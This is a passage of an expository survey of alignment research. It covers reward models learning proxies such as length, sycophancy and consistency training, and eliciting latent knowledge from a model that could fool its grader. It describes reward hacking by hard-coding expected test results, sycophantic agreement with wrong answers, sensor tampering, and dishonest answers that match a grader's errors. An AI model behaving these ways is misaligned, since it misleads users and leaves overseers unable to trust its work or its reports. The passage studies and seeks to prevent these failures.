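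A reward model can also learn a proxy. If the preferred answer is longer in most comparisons, scoring answers by length fits most of the data. A comparison in which the better answer is shorter is the equivalent of a distinguishing level.

### Length is not always a nuisance

Comparison data contain many such cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches for features that predict the label, without needing a list of suspected features. In RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, the program found that length and formatting often marked the rejected answer in one group of questions. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label without error.

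Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from correctness. For each school mathematics question in a set, they collected an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer, almost three times as long. A reward model that scores answers by correctness should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. An older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length, were instead more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded.

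Fein and colleagues therefore want length to make no difference when correctness is the same, but they don't want a reward model that ignores length altogether. If someone asks for a 100-word article, length is part of what counts as success.

Their remedy is to find the direction in the network's internal activity that separates padded answers from concise ones, and remove it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also starts from named features of style, such as the number of characters or paragraphs, so both methods require someone to suspect the cue first.

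### Crome's two kinds of pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome that is meant to work without such suspicions. It adds two kinds of training pairs to about 60,000 ordinary comparisons:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives a question with its two answers and lists five attributes that matter for that question, such as accuracy or clarity.
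2. It rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute, and the preferred answer to make one attribute worse, while trying to keep everything else the same. Each rewrite and its original form a causal pair, and the label says that the better version wins.
3. A program takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. This is a neutral pair, and its label is a tie.
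4. A reward model trained only on the ordinary comparisons makes a prediction for each new pair. Crome keeps the pairs for which this prediction misses the target by more than 0.2.
5. A new reward model trains on the ordinary comparisons and the remaining pairs together.

The target probability is near 1 for the better answer in a causal pair and near 0.5 for either answer in a neutral pair. The filter therefore keeps a causal pair if the earlier model gave the better answer a probability below 0.8, and a neutral pair if the model gave either answer a probability above 0.7.

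In an invented example of a causal pair, the question is "At what temperature does water boil?" and the answer is "100 °C at sea level, and lower on a high mountain." The rewrite changes "lower" to "higher", which makes the answer wrong. The two answers have almost the same length and the same format, so a reward model that scores only length or format has no basis for preferring the correct one. A neutral pair could use two correct answers about boiling water, one a single sentence and the other a bulleted list under a heading, both attached to the question "How do I repot a fern?" Neither answers that question, so the formatting should not raise the score.

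If Δ is the difference between the two scores, training tries to reduce these quantities:

- for a causal pair, −log σ(Δ), with the better answer first
- for a neutral pair, −½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The causal quantity is about 0.13 at Δ = 2 and keeps falling as the gap widens. The neutral quantity is about 1.13 at Δ = 2 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal.

Causal pairs give the reward model examples in which the intended goal and many of its proxies disagree, and neutral pairs train an invariance. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) groups Crome with methods that strengthen the intended attributes, as opposed to methods that weaken surface cues. Its example of the latter is RRM, an earlier method that builds extra comparisons from answers to other questions. Crome's neutral pairs also weaken surface cues, so it combines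 the two approaches.

### What the higher scores measure

RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The 2025 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports gains over RRM of up to 5.4 percentage points on average, 13.2 in safety and 7.2 in reasoning. In the conference version (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the gains are 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1 points, averaged over three training runs, and average accuracy rises from 82.5% to 87.8%. Across three base networks and two reward model designs, the average gain ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points.

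Crome scored slightly lower than an ordinary reward model, 74.0% against 74.6%, on new comparisons from the same source as the training data. This would be expected if Crome had stopped using cues that still predict the preferred response in that data.

The researchers also selected 761 RewardBench questions in which the correct answer was shorter by at least 100 tokens. These come close to distinguishing levels for the proxy "longer is better". An ordinary reward model was right on 63.5% of them, RRM on 67.7% and Crome on 83.2%. Some of this improvement may have another cause, because Crome improved most on safety questions, where the correct answer is often a one-line refusal and the wrong one a long set of instructions.

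The safety scores have a similar weakness. Given what *UNMASK* found in RewardBench 2, a reward model could do well on safety questions by scoring apologies highly. A test using best-of-N selection makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In this test, a language model wrote several answers to each of a set of harmful and harmless requests, and the reward model chose one. With 32 answers per request, the chosen answer complied with harmful requests 39.4% of the time under Crome, 41.7% under RRM and 42.1% under the ordinary reward model. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at about 6% under all three, whereas they should have risen under Crome if it had simply raised the scores of refusals.

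Best-of-N selection is a hard test because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Crome slowed the rise in compliance with harmful requests but did not stop it. The rate went from 32.2% with 2 answers to 39.4% with 32. On general questions, Crome's advantage over the ordinary reward model grew with the number of answers. With 4 answers, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the ordinary model's in 14%. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. The remaining cases were ties.

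When the researchers used reward models to train a language model, they included ODIN, a method that scores length and quality separately. Training with ODIN produced answers about half as long as those from ordinary training, but they won only 41.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 52.4% for ordinary training and 59.9% for Crome. Removing the length cue apparently reduced quality too.

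### Causal pairs alone and with ties

Srivastava and colleagues also trained versions of Crome without neutral pairs or with other kinds of neutral pair. One alternative pairs an answer with a paraphrase of itself. Another, the aligned rewrite, gives the rejected answer the content of the preferred one but keeps the rejected answer's style. Both keep the original question. The table shows the gain over RRM in percentage points. Chat-Hard is the harder of RewardBench's two groups of chat questions, and reWordBench applies changes such as paraphrases and extra punctuation to RewardBench.

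| Pairs added | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | Safety | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +9.2 |
| Causal and unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +8.1 |
| Causal and paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +9.9 |
| Causal and aligned rewrite | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +12.5 |

Causal pairs alone produce the whole safety gain and most of the gain in the RewardBench average. Adding ties on unrelated questions raises that average by about 2 more points, nearly all of it from Chat-Hard. The paper states that every kind of neutral pair improved on causal pairs alone, but these figures don't support that. On reWordBench, which measures invariance most directly, ties on unrelated questions slightly reduced the gain, while both kinds of neutral pair that keep the original question increased it.

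A small calculation suggests why. Let q be the quality of an answer to the question, L the number of bullet points, and b the points a reward model gives for each bullet. If the score is q + b · L, two answers to an unrelated question have about the same q, so a tie requires b = 0. But the score could also be

r · (q + b · L),

where r is 1 for a relevant answer and 0 for an irrelevant one. Both answers then score 0 on the unrelated question for any value of b, and the reward model can go on rewarding bullets wherever the answer is relevant. The neutral pairs fit both formulas, so the network's inductive bias has to decide between them. The 2025 version describes the lesson of these pairs in a way that fits the second formula: bullet points may still earn a reward, but only in an answer that addresses the question.

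### Who decides what counts

Srivastava and colleagues say they produce their pairs "without any knowledge of spurious factors", which is true in that nobody has to list "length" or "bullet points" as cues to ignore. But Gemini lists what to reward, and anything not on that list may be treated as a cue to ignore. A language model in Crome therefore makes the same kind of choice for each question as the designer of the yellow-line maze, who had to choose between colour and shape.

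In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes that should matter, although elsewhere the paper gives format and length as typical spurious features. Both classifications are reasonable, because this user asked for a table. A fixed list of nuisances would have been wrong here, which supports Crome's approach, but the example also shows that the goal enters when Gemini decides which attributes matter.

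When the researchers replaced Gemini's lists with a fixed list (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice), accuracy on RewardBench fell considerably. The same procedure had made the reward model sensitive to the wrong things. The lists also vary with the model that writes them. On 50 questions, Gemini and a smaller model, Gemma 3, agreed on about 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes. Reward models trained with Gemma's lists and rewrites reached 85.2% on RewardBench, still above RRM. Gemini scored only 85.0% when the researchers used it directly to choose between answers, so Crome does more than copy Gemini's judgement, even though it was trained with Gemini's lists and rewrites.

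Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom, and the list of attributes includes accuracy, clarity and three others but omits safety. No causal pair will show that a warning against mixing bleach with ammonia improves an answer, so the reward model has to learn this from the ordinary comparisons. Aligned rewrites could work against that learning, because if two answers match on all five listed attributes and only one contains the warning, the tie label trains the reward model to ignore the warning.

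Ties on unrelated questions carry a milder version of this risk, because the quality of a response does not always depend on the question. For example, instructions for making a poison are worse than a refusal even when the user asked about ferns. This seems to have done little harm in the ablation, where the safety gain fell only from 13.5 to 13.2 points.

Even a complete list of causal attributes would not settle how to trade one off against another. Each causal pair is meant to change one attribute, and its target is always near 1, so it shows which direction is better but not, for example, how much clarity to give up for accuracy. In one RewardBench question, a user wants help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour. The answer labelled correct declines and recommends a lawyer, but Crome, RRM and the ordinary reward model all scored the draft higher. Srivastava and colleagues call this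 case subjective, and it is far from obvious that the benchmark's label is right.

### When a rewrite changes more than one attribute

Rewriting a text is less precise than moving a coin. To make an answer more complete, Gemini usually has to add something, which makes it longer. If most improved answers are longer, the causal pairs again link quality to length, the proxy they were supposed to remove. In the global warming example, the rewrite for conciseness dropped the table's header row, although the user had asked for a table. A language model then compared the two versions as a check and rejected the rewrite.

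Neutral pairs are the second safeguard. Crome can attach a short answer and its longer, more complete rewrite to an unrelated question and label the two a tie. The longer answer then gets no extra reward for its length in that pair, though the calculation with bullet points also applies here.

The researchers checked their causal pairs for two side effects. Differences in length clustered closer to zero than in the ordinary comparisons, and another language model rated the improved answers about as free of flattery as the originals. These results are reassuring about length and flattery, but the researchers could check only for cues they had already named. The 2025 version includes a theorem in which the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. However, the theorem assumes that changing an intended attribute never changes a spurious one, so it doesn't cover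 cases where making an answer more complete also makes it longer. The same version leaves open whether Crome works on entirely new kinds of cue.

### Tracing an unnamed cue to the training data

Another approach is to start from a failure and work backwards. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, study the later stage of training, in which developers turn a language model into an assistant. They assemble the data for this from many separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and each collection may also contain patterns that nobody intended. The researchers' tool TURF looks for these patterns. In preparation, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt and ten of every response in the training data, and a program sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. Given a prompt that produced a bad response, TURF then does the following:

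1. It describes the bad response and selects the descriptions most responsible for the failure.
2. It finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
3. It counts which groups of prompt descriptions occur alongside them.
4. It reports the feature of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

Tülu 3, an assistant with public training data, sometimes wrote code when a user had merely phrased a question formally. TURF found formal vocabulary in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single collection of coding exercises. A designer listing possible nuisances would be unlikely to think of formal wording.

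A count like this shows only a correlation, so for another failure the researchers changed the training data and retrained. Tülu 3 had learned to deny true attributions as well as false ones, including Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod. About 250 training examples ask questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is that he didn't. Removing these examples reduced the false denials. Adding questions in the same format about real inventions, with correct answers, also reduced them. The retrained models still rejected over 90% of false attributions.

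The added questions serve the same purpose as levels with a moved coin. The rules "deny false attributions" and "deny every attribution" require the same response to each of the 250 original examples, so rewording those examples while keeping the old response would not distinguish the two rules. A question about a real invention distinguishes them, because only the second rule requires denying a true attribution.

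TURF needs access to the training data and a failure to start from. A companion tool, SURF, can search for failures, but someone has to describe the kind of failure first, so people must still recognise the unwanted behaviour even if they don't know what triggers it. TURF also covers only the stage of training in which the model imitates example responses. Later reinforcement learning strengthened some of the learned patterns and weakened others, with no clear rule.

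Murray and colleagues examined assistants. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar search in a reward model. Using 50 pairs of scored answers, the search identified six suspected cues, including needless elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Further training against such cues improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability. Numerical statements of uncertainty are a doubtful candidate for removal, however. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already undervalue uncertainty, with accuracy falling by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed some. A statement such as "about 70% likely" may also be either an honest estimate or an attempt to impress, and a high score doesn't show which it is.

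## Sycophancy: what consistency training can and cannot correct

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs or preferences at the expense of accuracy, for example by abandoning a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. A language model that learns to earn people's approval may also learn to agree with them. Many researchers blame training on human preferences, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) lists conflicting evidence. Some studies found that models agreed with users before that training began, while another concluded that models at that stage "barely cave". The studies disagree partly because they measure sycophancy differently.

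Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance. Let x be a question, g(x) the same question with the user's opinion added, and f(x) the model's answer to x. A model that ignores the opinion satisfies

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x.

This resembles the condition for harmless changes to an image, b(T(o)) = b(o). But b was the best action under the intended goal, whereas f is only the model's actual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions satisfies the equation for f, as does one that gives the same answer to every question. Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency with training on correct answers or rewards to prevent such trivial solutions.

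The user's opinion is a nuisance feature only for some questions. It is irrelevant to what 2 + 2 is but highly relevant to which film the user would enjoy.

### Training on the model's own answers

Consistency training teaches a model to respond alike to related versions of an input, usually with its own answers as targets. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two forms of it. Chua and colleagues had introduced the simpler one, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), in 2024. It works as follows:

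1. The designer takes a multiple-choice question that contains no opinion. This is the clean prompt.
2. The designer makes a second version in which the user favours an incorrect option, for example by adding "I like answer A" to a question about 2 + 2 where option A is 5.
3. The model, as it is before this training, answers the clean prompt. The program stores the answer as the target.
4. The program trains the model to give the stored answer to the version with the opinion.

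If y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of the stored answer, the last step minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | question with opinion, earlier words of the answer).

The procedure is a form of augmentation for text, since it changes the input and keeps the target. In the jumping game, the designer could prove that the old target was still correct, but here the target is only as good as the model's answer to the clean prompt. Nobody has to write or check that answer, although the designer must know which options are wrong in order to write the opinions.

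Irpan and colleagues prefer the model's own answers to a fixed collection because the collection may follow outdated guidelines or come from an older, weaker model. In one of their comparisons, they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic.

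### Matching the model's internal activity

The other form, activation consistency training (ACT), compares what happens inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, and for each word or piece of a word it keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates. Write h(l, t) for the numbers at layer l and position t. ACT minimises the average, over layers and positions, of

‖h_new(l, t) on the question with the opinion − h_old(l, t) on the clean question‖²,

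where "old" means the model before training. It compares only the positions in the longest ending that the two prompts share. If the opinion comes first, for example, these are the positions of the question that follows it. The model never trains on an answer, only on how it reads the prompt.

Before building this method, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on questions that included a user's wrong suggestion, and overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model then avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

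The two methods change a model in different ways. When Gemma 3 4B was trained with BCT, its activations on the two versions of a question moved further apart, while ACT barely raised the probability of the stored answers. Both methods still reduced sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the wrong answer the user had suggested, and its accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions.

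| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | MMLU: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

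The Gemma models improved by roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini, which was already the least sycophantic, improved by 3.2 points with BCT. Its 0.7-point gain with ACT is within the margin of error, and both methods slightly lowered Gemini's MMLU score. BCT also worked much better than ACT against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into fulfilling harmful requests.

Every choice of the suggested answer counts as sycophancy in these scores, although a model that gets a tenth of the clean questions wrong would sometimes pick that answer without the suggestion. The scores also don't show whether the models learned to ignore the user's suggestion or to reject it. The user always favours an incorrect option in the training pairs, so both rules lead to the same answer whenever the model's clean answer is correct, which is most of the time. The test suggestions were wrong too, so a model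 that had learned to contradict users would score well. Adding pairs in which the user suggests the correct option would separate the two rules.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to ignore too much of what users write, and that their tests for this were not exhaustive. They also note that their methods assume the model already behaves well on clean prompts, and can make the model consistently unsafe if it doesn't.

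### Models that learned to confirm

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models for which this last assumption is false. They fine-tuned seven openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, meaning they trained them further on a small set of examples. This produced 108 models, each with one of four kinds of misbehaviour. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured whether the misbehaviour became more or less common.

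BCT and ACT were two of the seven methods. In the other five, the model writes new answers to a set of prompts and then trains on them. For example, it may keep the most confident of three answers, revise a draft, or keep an answer only if it comes out the same in another format.

The sycophantic models learned from problems about the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke et al., 2025) introduced this data. The user asks for the answer in some examples, and proposes an answer and asks for confirmation in others. The proposed answer is always correct, so the assistant always confirms it. "Confirm what the user proposes" and "confirm what is true" therefore require the same response in every example, just as "go right" and "get the coin" required the same moves in CoinRun.

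The two rules lead to different responses when the user proposes a wrong answer. Suppose a user believes that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, because dividing 56 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14. The correct answer is 7. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on their data and found that it became better at arithmetic but also more likely to confirm wrong answers like this one, even when it answered correctly without the user's proposal. The sycophancy spread to other mathematics and, more weakly, to questions about capital cities and medical advice.

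They also tried to prevent this by adding examples in which the assistant rejects a false claim. Only rejections of wrong greatest common divisors protected the model on greatest-common-divisor problems, but rejections of false claims about capital cities did not. Results varied a lot between training runs, but they suggest that separating examples may need to resemble the situations where the model would otherwise fail. In CoinRun, where all levels belonged to one game, coins near the end of the level had been enough.

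After Africa and Mani used about 20 examples in which the user proposes a correct answer, their models agreed with wrong answers 77.6% of the time on average. Consistency training with ACT then raised this rate by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and the rate fell in only 2 of 20 runs. Consistency training with BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but the rate fell in 7 of 20 runs, so this increase could be due to chance.

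Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in 43 of 174 runs. The other 131 include runs with no change, and a model that already agrees with nearly every wrong answer has little room to get worse. The five answer-writing methods raised sycophancy by about 4 points on average, and most of that came from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. Sycophancy rose 19.8 points in that version and fell 0.2 points in the assistant version. If all five models in this comparison count equally, the remaining three barely changed on average.

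Africa and Mani conclude that assistant training protects against this effect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a supporting study in which such training mainly made models firmer.

### What the reference answer passes on

The same two methods reduced sycophancy in one paper and raised it in the other, which Africa and Mani attribute to the answers used as training targets. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic. The greatest-common-divisor models were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts often contained the behaviour that the training was meant to remove.

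The equation makes the point precise. Let f₀ be the model before consistency training and f the model afterwards. If the training succeeds perfectly, then

f(g(x)) = f₀(x) for every training question x.

The new model answers a question correctly when the user's opinion is included exactly when the old model, f₀, answered it correctly without the opinion. Invariance training preserves whatever goal determined f₀'s answer to the clean question. If f₀ answers clean questions by working out what is true, the new model does the same when the user states an opinion, but if f₀ follows a proxy, the new model follows that proxy on both versions.

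Sycophancy differs from running right in CoinRun, where changing the colours left the proxy's action unchanged and so could never provide evidence against it. A model that agrees with every user changes its answer when the user's opinion changes, so it violates the invariance. If the reference answer is correct, a BCT pair is also separating data, because the target differs from the answer the user suggests. The recoloured line in the maze had the same double role, but there the designer chose the target, whereas in BCT the model's existing behaviour determines it.

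This explanation of the results is less certain than the equation. The paper's example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and proposes no answer, so the model has nothing to agree with. Its reply might still open with a needless confirmation or contain a wrong calculation, but Africa and Mani don't report how often either happened.

The pairs also differ in form from those of Irpan and colleagues, in which both prompts contain the same question text. In the greatest-common-divisor example, one prompt ends with the two numbers and the other with "Is this right?" Training a model to have similar internal activity at those two endings differs from training it to process the same question in the same way.

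A cleaner test would use the same sycophantic models and prompts but take the reference answers from the original models, before they were trained to be sycophantic. If the explanation is right, sycophancy should fall.

As a control for the answer-writing methods, Africa and Mani trained models on their own most probable answer to each prompt, with no scoring or choosing. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points. Most of the methods that scored, filtered or revised answers did worse, which suggests that those steps contribute to the rise in sycophancy, although the comparison was small and the answers also differed in how randomly the models generated them. When a separate reward model chose the answers, sycophancy still fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was only 1.5 points.

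### Restaurant reviews and the word "ambiance"

Another group of models learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Africa and Mani kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that didn't. A model could therefore rate a review by the customer's opinion of the restaurant or by whether the review mentioned ambiance. The test used 4,279 reviews for which the two rules gave different ratings, such as one that complained about the food but praised the dining room. After the initial training, the models followed the ambiance rule on 40.3% of them.

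Consistency training had no systematic effect on this failure. It reduced reliance on ambiance in 86 of 173 runs (50%). BCT reduced reliance by an average of 13.2 points, with reductions in 14 of 20 runs. ACT increased it by an average of 9.5 points, with reductions in 6 of 20 runs. With so few runs, neither result is clearly different from chance.

An invented example shows why invariance might not help here. A model gives a positive review a 1 because the word "ambiance" is missing. If it is then trained to keep that rating when a neutral sentence about the ambiance is added, it learns to give both versions a 1. The word no longer affects the rating on this pair, but the rating is still wrong because the reference answer was already based on the word's absence. Training on the customer's actual rating, say a 4, would correct the model on both versions.

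In the sycophancy case, removing the opinion from the prompt also removes what the proxy responds to. The reviews have no equivalent clean version, because the model has learned to treat both a mention of ambiance and its absence as evidence.

### Why did reward hacking fall?

The largest effects in the study went in the opposite direction. Some models had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing a program that contains the expected test results instead of computing them. They did this in 76.1% of cases on average. ACT reduced the rate by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5, and 39 of the 40 runs improved. Both methods also reduced emergent misalignment by about 17 points. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model harmful more broadly.

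Africa and Mani attribute the improvement mainly to a shift in the training distribution. The answers a consistency method produces differ as a group, in style and content, from those the model would normally give, and training on them changes the model even if nobody has selected the better ones. This would explain why a model that hacks can improve when trained on its own answers, though one might expect those answers to pass on its goal and keep it hacking.

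Their evidence comes from the answer-writing methods. They prove that choosing the highest-scoring answer increases misbehaviour if high-scoring answers misbehave more often, and reduces it if they misbehave less often. In most cases they measured, the rate of misbehaviour barely varied with score, so selection should have had little effect. Using one answer per prompt, with no selection, also worked about as well as choosing among up to 16.

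The source of the answers mattered more. When half of them came from another model with 8 billion parameters, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When half were better answers from a stronger model with 70 billion parameters, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%.

That evidence doesn't directly explain the falls of about 50 points, because BCT and ACT don't choose among candidate answers. Training on the single most probable answer reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, and BCT reduced it by 34.4 points more on the models where Africa and Mani compared the two. So training a model on its own answers accounts for only a small part of BCT's effect. The researchers say there is still no complete causal account.

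Damage to the models may partly explain this. In the paper's breakdown by method, models scored about 52% on MMLU after the answer-writing methods, but 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, where guessing would give 25%. A separate breakdown by model doesn't agree with these figures, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But a model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to carry out a clever trick. The same damage makes the sycophancy results for ACT and BCT hard to interpret. By contrast, MMLU scores moved by less than 3 points in Irpan and colleagues' experiments.

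Africa and Mani also suggest that consistency training removes variable behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. When models of two sizes answered the same prompts, a standard measure of the distance between their answer distributions was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

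The pattern didn't hold in larger models. In models with 70 billion parameters, the answer-writing methods increased reward hacking in all 10 runs, by 23.0 points on average, and reduced reliance on ambiance in 9 of 10. The researchers suspect that larger models reward hack more coherently, which would make the behavior harder to remove. They had only one training run for each combination of model and method, so these results are exploratory. Still, developers can't safely assume that a method tested on a small model will have the same effect on a large one.

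These results don't contradict the equation about reference answers, which describes what perfect copying would do. They show that real training also changes other things, including a model's style and general ability, and that those changes can outweigh the effect of copying.

### Better copying and better references

Other researchers have improved the copying. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that fixed target answers lead a model to memorise their wording. In their method, the model that is learning writes its own answer to the question with the opinion. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean question and calculates how probable it would have found each word of that answer. For the word at position t, the training signal is

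δₜ = log p_new(yₜ | question with opinion) − log p_old(yₜ | clean question),

where both probabilities also take the earlier words of the answer into account. Suppose the user has insisted on option C, and the learning model gives "C" a probability of 0.6 while the frozen copy gives it 0.1. Then δ is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes "C" less likely. When the two agree, δ is zero. Because the model writes new answers throughout, it gets corrections for the mistakes it currently makes.

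On-policy training reduced the average rate at which three models chose the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced it to 11.2%. To avoid counting ordinary errors as sycophancy, Han and colleagues also used a measure that subtracts how often a model picks the same wrong answer when nobody suggests it. That measure fell by 76% to 85% with on-policy training and by 36% to 72% with BCT. On-policy training also did less damage. One model lost 15 to 35 points on three tests of general ability after BCT, but stayed within about 7 points of its original scores after on-policy training.

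In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead looked for better places inside the network to compare. One of their methods matches the model's attention, the weights that determine which earlier words it draws on at each point. Across five ordinary assistant models, this method reduced sycophancy on new examples more than BCT did.

Attention is a plausible target for training, given a separate finding by Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026). In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, they found that a small number of attention components in the early layers carry the user's stated opinion. Disabling these components greatly reduced sycophancy with little effect on factual accuracy. But when a user only asked "Are you sure?", different components suppressed the correct answer, so training on stated opinions may give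 little protection against that kind of pressure.

All these methods still depend on a reference. Han and colleagues note that their training signal is limited by what the frozen copy does with its own prompt, and that it weakens if no prompt makes the copy behave correctly. Both they and Gautam and colleagues started with models that mostly answered clean questions well, so neither paper contradicts what Africa and Mani found.

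The reference prompt can also be the longer one. In another experiment, Han and colleagues improved the frozen copy's answers by adding important information to its prompt, such as a warning that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The learning model saw only a parent's request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes, and had to learn to mention the danger unprompted. On new safety topics, the on-policy method did better than training on fixed answers in two of three models and equally well in the third.

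A similar reference for the greatest-common-divisor models could include the correct answer or an instruction to calculate it before judging the user's proposal. This would help only if a model that has learned to confirm everything still uses the answer or follows the instruction.

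## Honest answers and answers the grader accepts: when separating data cannot be labelled

People can check a model's greatest common divisor by recomputing it, but for some questions nobody can supply the correct answer, and a capable model may be most useful on these. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. People use the predictions to choose actions, but some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look good whatever is really happening. The model may have information about the tampering that the pictures don't show, and the problem is to train it to report that information.

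Friedl and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a model learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct. Suppose an engineer labels the training examples and gets every label right. The labels fit both the goal of reporting what the model believes about the code and the goal of predicting what the engineer would say. These goals call for different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Such code would separate the goals, as a moved coin did in CoinRun, but the engineer can't label it correctly. A regret-based search wouldn't solve this because it needs a correct reward, and ACE's single human choice wouldn't because it needs a person who can recognise the right outcome.

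Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable one, and truthful if it is correct. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong. They prove that the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones for an agent with enough capability and information. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty too, but only where someone can tell which answers are true.

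### Ambiguous and divergent goals

Write Best(U, σ) for the set of policies that earn the most under goal U in setting σ. A setting is a distribution of situations, such as programs of a certain kind. Training covers some settings, and the agent may meet others later. For two goals U and W, goal ambiguity, or goal-environment ambiguity in Friedl and colleagues' terms, means that

Best(U, σ) = Best(W, σ) for every training setting σ.

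This could be harmless, because the two goals might also agree everywhere else. They therefore add a second definition. W substantially diverges from U if, in some setting, every policy in Best(W, σ) earns far less under U than the best policy would.

This condition is stronger than the one for a distinguishing level, which requires only that one of the proxy's best policies lose something. Friedl and colleagues do not quantify "far less". If the engineer misjudges one program in a thousand, a model that copies the engineer loses only 0.001 points per answer, which is hardly a large divergence. The worrying settings consist largely of code that fools the engineer.

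### Why training can produce the wrong goal

Their Lemma 1 concerns any training method that might output any agent whose behaviour is optimal in the training settings. If those settings are ambiguous between the training goal U and a substantially divergent goal W, the method may output an agent with goal misgeneralization. The proof constructs such an agent:

1. Take an agent that follows a best policy for W in every setting, inside and outside training.
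2. In the training settings, that policy is also best for U, because the two sets of best policies are the same.
3. The agent therefore earns the highest possible training reward, so the method might output it.
4. Because W diverges from U, there is a new setting where the agent competently pursues W and does very badly by U.

This argument does not depend on the number of training examples. Step 2 requires only that Best(W, σ) lie inside Best(U, σ), which is a weaker condition than the definition and holds in the CoinRun variant where every route to the far end crosses the coin. The proof therefore works whenever training contains no distinguishing levels, even if the two goals are not strictly ambiguous.

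### An engineer who makes mistakes

The first of the two theorems covers an engineer who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the engineer's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose the engineer usually overlooks faults that occur when two parts of a program write to the same file. On one such program, the agent is 95% sure that the code is faulty and 80% sure that the engineer will approve it. Answering "correct" earns 0.8 points on average, and answering "faulty" 0.2. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore give an answer it doesn't believe. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent with optimal training behaviour is dishonest in this way.

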